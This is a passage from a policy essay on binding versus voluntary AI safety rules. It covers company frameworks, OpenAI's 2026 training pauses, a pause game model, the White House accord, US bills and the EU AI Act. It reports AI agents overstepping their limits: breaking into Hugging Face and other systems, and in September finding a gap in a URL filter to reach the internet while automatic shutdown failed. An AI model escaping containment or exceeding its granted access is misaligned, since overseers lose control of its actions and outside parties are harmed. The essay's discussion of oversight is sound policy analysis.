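- a cost to the company if it breaks the promise

A pledge to "develop AI responsibly" has none of these. The three leading developers' frameworks do better, at least on the first two.

| | Trigger | Promised action | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026 version) | Its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant and that Anthropic is leading the race | Delay development | Anthropic's leaders |
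| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | A model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability | Put safeguards in place during development as well as before release | OpenAI's leaders |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Review the safeguards, and release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Google's own review bodies |

The weak point in all three is that the company judges itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board, and the company loses money and time if they decide to stop.

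The frameworks also set no penalty for breaking them, and California's $1 million fine is too small to make up for that.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

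The October 2024 version widened the exception beyond rogue states. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. Under the new version, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, used the replaceability defense, telling *TIME* that stopping would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. In return, Anthropic promised to publish more about its models' risks and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

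The change is partly defensible, because Anthropic made it openly and a modest promise that a company intends to keep is better than a grand one that it doesn't. But people make promises partly to bind themselves when keeping them becomes hard, and Anthropic gave up this one as competition grew fiercer, with nobody able to stop it.

The new trigger would also work badly if every company adopted it. If two developers were nearly level and each believed the other was slightly ahead, neither would have promised to delay, even though both could think the danger enormous.

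Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made at least some of their restraint conditional on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google wrote in 2025 that its use of its own protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

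### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and eight more that September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the main ones, including testing models before release, investing in cybersecurity, labeling AI-generated content and sharing information about risks. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would do it or who would hold the companies to account.

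In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies, including Apple, which had joined in 2024, on public evidence that they had kept each promise. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%.

The companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could count only what was public, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, and it may have had good reasons to keep its security measures private. But when a company doesn't disclose what it has done, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise.

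At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. This promise was much stronger than those of 2023 because it specified when the companies would stop.

Most of the signatories published frameworks, but the documents were thin. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified which AI abilities would make it pause development, so it is unclear what would trigger the stop they promised in Seoul.

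Some signatories didn't even publish a framework. Z.ai signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that it still hadn't published one. The company has faced no obvious consequences for this.

The 2023 promises were supposed to be a stopgap. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as steps to take "now" while the government moved urgently toward regulation. Three years later, the US still had no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers.

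### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI gave the best evidence so far that a framework can make a company slow down. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

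On August 18 OpenAI went further and announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for adding safeguards throughout training: Astra's abilities and the break-in at Hugging Face. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

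The framework worked as intended here. OpenAI acted on a possibility without waiting for proof. However, it had just been through the most embarrassing accident in its history, so it might have slowed down even without the framework.

The second pause followed another escape. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

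OpenAI noticed this escape far sooner than the one in July. It reported that its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | An agent reached the internet during training |
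| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks, as announced | Until October 1, 11 days after the escape |
| Who decided when to resume | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Before ending the September pause, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to make further deliberate attempts to break the system's defenses. Those are sensible conditions, but OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met them. Customers couldn't tell that anything had stopped, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running. A rival deciding whether to pause as well would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

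Anthropic also seems to have held back some work. The Chinese newspaper *Beijing Business Today* reported that the company had paused nonessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after break-ins by its own models.

These pauses were real and probably expensive, since computing power sat idle. But a company that keeps losing control of its agents has its own reasons to stop for a fortnight and repair the system, much as an airline grounds a plane with a faulty engine. We can infer much less from them about whether OpenAI would stop for a year, while its competitors continued, because nobody knew how to make the next model safe.

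### Why each company keeps going

A simple game shows why a longer pause is difficult. Two companies each decide whether to pause or continue. The numbers are invented and stand for how good each result is for a company, counting both its profits and safety.

| | Company B pauses | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

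If company B pauses, company A gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Promising to pause doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking the promise. Now suppose that someone can impose a penalty of 2 on any company that continues. If its rival pauses, a company that continues gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by pausing too. If its rival continues, it gets −1 by continuing, less than the 0 it would get by pausing. Each company therefore does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, so it need not be ruinous, but it must be certain enough that the companies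 expect it to be imposed.

Companies can sometimes cooperate without a penalty if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company pauses as long as the other does, but never pauses again once the other has cheated. A company that cheats gains 1 immediately and then loses 2 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain on average if the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

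That seems easy to satisfy only because it assumes that each company immediately sees what the other did. The chance of another round has to be at least 58% if cheating takes two rounds to discover, and at least 80% if it takes five. Inspectors who could confirm that a training run had stopped would therefore make cooperation easier, even if they had no power to punish anyone.

Repeated dealing may also work poorly in the AI race. If a company believes its next model will help it build the one after and put it permanently ahead, it has little reason to fear what its rivals will do later.

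Reputation can take the place of a penalty if customers, staff or investors punish a company that breaks its word. Suppose a company that continues while its rival pauses loses 1.5 in goodwill. Continuing alone is then worth 2.5, less than it would get by pausing too. But people tend to be more forgiving when everyone does the same thing. If a company loses only 0.5 when both continue, it gets 0.5 by continuing and nothing by pausing alone. Each company should then do whatever it expects the other to do, so reputation can sustain a joint pause but may not be enough to start one.

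The numbers also depend on what the companies' leaders believe. Someone who thinks that racing ahead may well kill everyone, including their own family, should not value winning the race at 4. If continuing alone is worth only 2 to both companies, each prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to pause too. They would then need a way to verify the pause, but no penalty for breaking it. So the most pessimistic leaders should find it easiest to agree on a pause, if they mean what they say and their investors let them act on it.

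The game leaves out any developer that hasn't joined the agreement. If a third company keeps racing, the two that pause each get a payoff of less than 3. More companies are also harder to monitor.

### The September call

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly argued that labs may have to slow down because AI is automating more of the research while monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

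The game helps explain why people call for a slowdown while running the companies that would have to slow down. Each company prefers a joint pause to a joint race, even though it won't pause alone. This doesn't prove that they are sincere, because a leader who expected no agreement could call for one and get credit for being responsible without having to slow down.

The call also came with a request for relief from antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the main sellers of a product agree to delay better versions of it, they resemble a cartel, and customers can sue for three times what they lost. Each company can pause on its own without this risk, and companies can generally share safety research, but an agreement on how fast to develop AI is harder to defend.

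The request for antitrust relief is reasonable if the relief is narrow. Lawmakers could protect safety agreements that a public body has approved, without letting companies discuss prices or divide up customers. Companies can also already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan before they carry it out. A broad exemption would be dangerous because the largest developers could agree on a pace of development that protected their lead and claim it was for safety.

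Relief from antitrust law would not be enough, because it would remove a penalty for cooperating without adding one for cheating. In the game above, each company would still do better by continuing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, accepted a similar point and proposed combining collective action by the labs with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier.

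Critics doubted that the companies should set the pace. Karpf, for instance, wanted regulation to change what is profitable. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* described the events around the call as "strange and perhaps positive" and pointed to product liability, which could slow a company down without an agreement with its rivals.

### The White House accord

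The White House responded with an agreement that did not slow anybody down. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, in which each company makes four commitments:

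1. Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack or get into systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are working.
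4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first commitment covers training, so it would apply to accidents like the July break-in. But none of the four requires a company to delay or stop anything. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass, as it could under Illinois's audits.

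Trump called the accord "morally binding." He didn't define the phrase, but his other remarks suggest that he expected the signatories to comply out of honor. He praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing," according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *Newsweek*'s coverage. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026) reports that he compared the document to a constitution and called it "a form of protection." The comparison is poor because courts enforce a constitution but not this accord.

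Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as part of a deliberate choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). *Newsweek* doubted that morality was a good way to regulate corporate boardrooms.

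Other responses were more favorable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the commitment in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though it left questions open. Zuckerberg described it as a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The text also leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law.

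The accord originally had no deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

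These deadlines have no legal force of their own. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who doesn't begin work until the summer. The Federal Trade Commission might pursue a company for deception if it falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. A company that openly missed the deadline would break its promise to the president but probably wouldn't break any law.

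The auditors could still be useful, because they will see things that rivals and the public can't. Under the accord, they report to the board of the company that hired them. If they told the other signatories or the government whether the company had kept its word, cheating would be discovered sooner and a joint pause would be easier to sustain.

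## What would binding safety rules add, and what would they cost?

Binding rules, unlike the White House accord, would let officials punish a company for ignoring them. Lawmakers are considering several kinds, from compulsory audits to a ban on releasing powerful models without a license. The stronger rules fix more of the failures of disclosure, but they do more damage when officials make a bad decision.

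### From audits to licenses

Mandatory audits help verify company reports that outsiders can't check. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records in June could have discovered that the company was not running its existing monitor on its hacking tests. But if auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, as they mostly will in Illinois, they can do little about a weak framework.

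The choice of auditor also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, points out that the framework relies on private assessors who would be starting from scratch. Government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. If lawmakers prefer private auditors, a regulator could assign one to each developer and bill the developer, so that no auditor could win clients by being lenient.

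An audit might confirm that a company understands a danger and is going ahead anyway. A duty of care could make that unlawful. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, but people usually can't sue until they have suffered a loss. A statute can let an agency act before anyone gets hurt. Such a duty is vague, though, so a developer might not know whether a month of testing was enough until an agency or court decided.

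Government standards can settle such questions in advance. They also stop a company from avoiding punishment by promising very little. For example, a standard could require every developer to monitor its agents during hacking tests and have a separate team confirm that the test environment is sealed. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked that the government, "not AI companies," set binding standards. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow.

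A government with the power to block models could act on warnings that nobody can act on otherwise. Under SB 53, California could not stop OpenAI's July tests, and the power to block only releases would not have helped, because OpenAI never meant to release the model involved. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend models that a company was using only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

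An order to stop is useless if the company can't carry it out. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to take emergency action. In September, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed after an agent reached the internet.

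Under a blocking power, a developer can release a model unless officials object in time, but under licensing it has to wait for their approval. If developers finish ten models in a year and the regulator has the staff to examine only six, the other four reach the public unexamined under a blocking power but have to wait under licensing. Licensing therefore protects better against dangers that officials haven't noticed, but an understaffed regulator would also delay harmless models.

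CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI itself openly advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first global AI safety summit in 2023. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal more recently proposed making developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them.

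The US government already does something like licensing, but no law sets out how it should work. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release in July. On June 12, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, reports that four members of Congress then wrote to ask about the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria.

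Informal control of this kind is quick, but companies can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials are protecting people or favoring a particular company. A licensing law could require published criteria and give companies a right of appeal.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills that were under consideration in early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

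| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Who sets the standard | The government | The government, which decides whether to approve each model | No binding federal safety standards |
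| How the government can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order | It can refuse approval | It can block a dangerous model |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. MONITOR has the strictest release rule, because no advanced model could come out without approval, but SAFE would also have evaluators test models before a company used them internally. FRONTIER includes a power to block but no binding safety standards, so developers would find it harder to predict what the government would object to.

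SAFE is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight," which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

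The July break-in happened during testing, before OpenAI was ready to use the model internally. Even SAFE might have missed it if its evaluators had started work only once the model was ready for that use. Evaluators inside the company would have had a good chance of noticing the agents' message board in May, but only if they could watch experiments as well as examine finished models.

Most of SAFE's requirements would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Eighteen months before the draft bill appeared, California had not yet passed SB 53. Some delay is reasonable for a testing program that has to hire people. Delay is harder to justify for a simple rule, such as requiring companies to monitor agents that can hack, because OpenAI already had a suitable monitor before the break-in.

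The July version of FRONTIER would have moved faster on some points. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, officials would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. A company that left a required safeguard off for 60 days could therefore have owed $60 million, while the total under SB 53 is unclear.

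But the July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws more broadly. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it was harmful overall as written because of its effect on state law. His concern was reasonable, because a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws could leave the public less protected.

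Amodei's November proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, come closest to SAFE. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company that made two such advances a year would spend four to six months waiting. Anthropic would lose a lot from this, since it is one of the leaders, but a slower race would also make its lead easier to defend.

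### What has passed

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

On September 29, the day the companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner could still seek an ordinary vote, but the Senate's leaders would first need to make time for one.

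Cruz was also negotiating the Senate draft with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader. The draft would have created the duty of care, overridden state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models. Companies would have had the right to challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of September, with no committee action possible before the election.

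The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills, because unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The Democrats' midterm victory may help, but a president who prefers "self-policing" could still veto a bill. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its sponsors call it a "floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

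### What Europe already requires

The European Union has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer has to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
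- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model against theft and other security threats

These duties began on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

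The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days of revenue, which for a large company is far more than California's maximum fine for one violation.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the Commission sent requests for information to some developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about three weeks after its powers began. The Commission was also looking into the incidents in which the companies' agents got into other organizations' systems.

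European officials disagree about whether this is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the Act can deal with the risks from autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticized its enforcement, partly because companies do too little to guard against losing control of their models.

The Act also has a gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. The OpenAI research model involved in the July break-in arguably fell into that category, although the company had other models on sale in Europe. Jahangir notes that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

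Companies also keep considerable discretion under the EU's rules. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which asks each developer to define the level of risk it considers acceptable. But the European Commission, unlike California, can reject that level and order the company to do more.

### A lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can have every power on this list and still fail, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA sets safety standards for aircraft and must certify a new design before any airline can fly passengers in it. But it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

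Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. It later made the software more powerful, and some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of the change. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died.

The FAA then issued a warning, ordering airlines to add instructions for dealing with the fault to their flight manuals, but it let the planes keep flying. The FAA estimated internally that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA followed two days later. U.S. airlines could not fly passengers in it again until the FAA approved Boeing's changes 20 months later.

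The FAA's standards did not help when the agency had incomplete information about the software. An AI regulator would also depend on developers' reports, so it would need to learn of problems early. California concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the July break-in. The July summary of FRONTIER lists loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning death or injury, which suggests that a similar break-in would be reportable.

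Independent checking might have exposed the software's weakness before the first crash. Boeing employees did much of the checking, and some felt pressure to keep the project on schedule. This is a good reason to prefer government evaluators, or auditors the developer can't choose, over auditors it hires.

Liability still mattered after certification rules failed to keep the 737 MAX safe. Boeing had to compensate the victims' families even though it held a valid certificate for the plane. In 2021 it also agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. An AI law should similarly let victims sue even if the government approved the model. The SAFE AI Act would help by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability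 the backstop that would create consequences for breaching a developer's other duties, but warns that lawmakers have to turn the principle into a workable standard.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Engineers understand most of the ways a plane can fail, and they have decades of crash reports to learn from. The FAA could also ground every 737 MAX in the country in a day. If a developer lets people download a dangerous model, no agency can get all the copies back, so a regulator would have to act before release.

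### What could go wrong with binding rules

Regulators know less than the companies they regulate. CAISI had a $15 million budget in June, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). That is about two hours of Anthropic's revenue. An agency that doesn't understand the models it reviews may block a safe one or approve a dangerous one. A mistaken approval could be worse than no review, because customers would trust it.

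More money would help CAISI supervise AI developers. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for the agency and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary. The $100 million is only 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue, but there are few developers to supervise. Evaluators working inside the companies would also learn much more than officials who read reports.

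A regulator also doesn't have to know how to make a model safe, because licensing requires the developer to prove that it is. Nobody yet knows how to prove this for the most powerful models, so officials would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and they could easily get this wrong. But much of the risk falls on people with no connection to the company, and a government that answers to them has a better claim to make that decision than a company that profits from going ahead.

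Another objection is that the leading companies will write the rules to suit themselves. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI has urged Congress to pass safety legislation while calling for "industry-led standards." David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios. Rules can protect big companies even if nobody intends it. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

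Lawmakers can limit this by exempting small companies whose models pose little danger. They can also publish the reasons for every decision, forbid evaluators from taking jobs at companies they have recently examined, and leave states free to pass stronger laws. These measures would not remove the problem, because the leading companies employ most of the experts and can afford the best lobbyists. Licensing is especially vulnerable, since a captured agency could keep new competitors out completely. But leaving the companies to write their own frameworks gives them even more influence over the rules.

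Standards could also go out of date within months, though this is more likely for rules about particular tests than for basic precautions such as sealing a test environment. Congress could put the durable requirements in the law and let an agency update the technical details. An agency that took 180 days to change each detail would still fall behind, so it would also need the power to issue temporary rules quickly.

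The best argument against the United States slowing AI development alone is that its rules would not bind every foreign rival. If an American developer were nine months ahead of its foreign competitors, one 90-day wait would cut its lead to about six months, and three could eliminate it. A less careful developer might then build the most powerful systems, and the world could be in more danger than before.

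The race with China is a much weaker argument against containment and monitoring, which slow a company down far less and protect it from its own agents. Warner argues in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can make AI safer without losing that race. He is probably right about rules of this kind. Foreign companies that sell in the United States would also have to follow American rules, just as OpenAI has to follow European ones. But people could still download a foreign model that its developer had never submitted for review.

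A longer wait would need an agreement between countries and a way to check that everyone kept to it. According to IAPP, OpenAI supports building global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities." Until such an agreement exists, a government could require waits only for models that would greatly increase their developer's abilities, so that the country used up its lead only where the danger was greatest.

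Finally, reviews delay benefits. If a new model would save 1,000 lives a month through better medical care, a three-month review would mean 3,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the disaster that officials feared would kill a million people, the review would save more than 3,000 lives on average only if it reduced the chance of that disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. Reviews of many models probably wouldn't reduce it that much.

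That makes long reviews of every model hard to defend, but it doesn't rule out reviewing the most dangerous ones. The delay also does less harm if hospitals can use the model during the review. The government could let hospitals start with a limited version under supervision, much as OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 before everyone else. That version wouldn't need the ability to break into other people's computers to help hospitals read scans.
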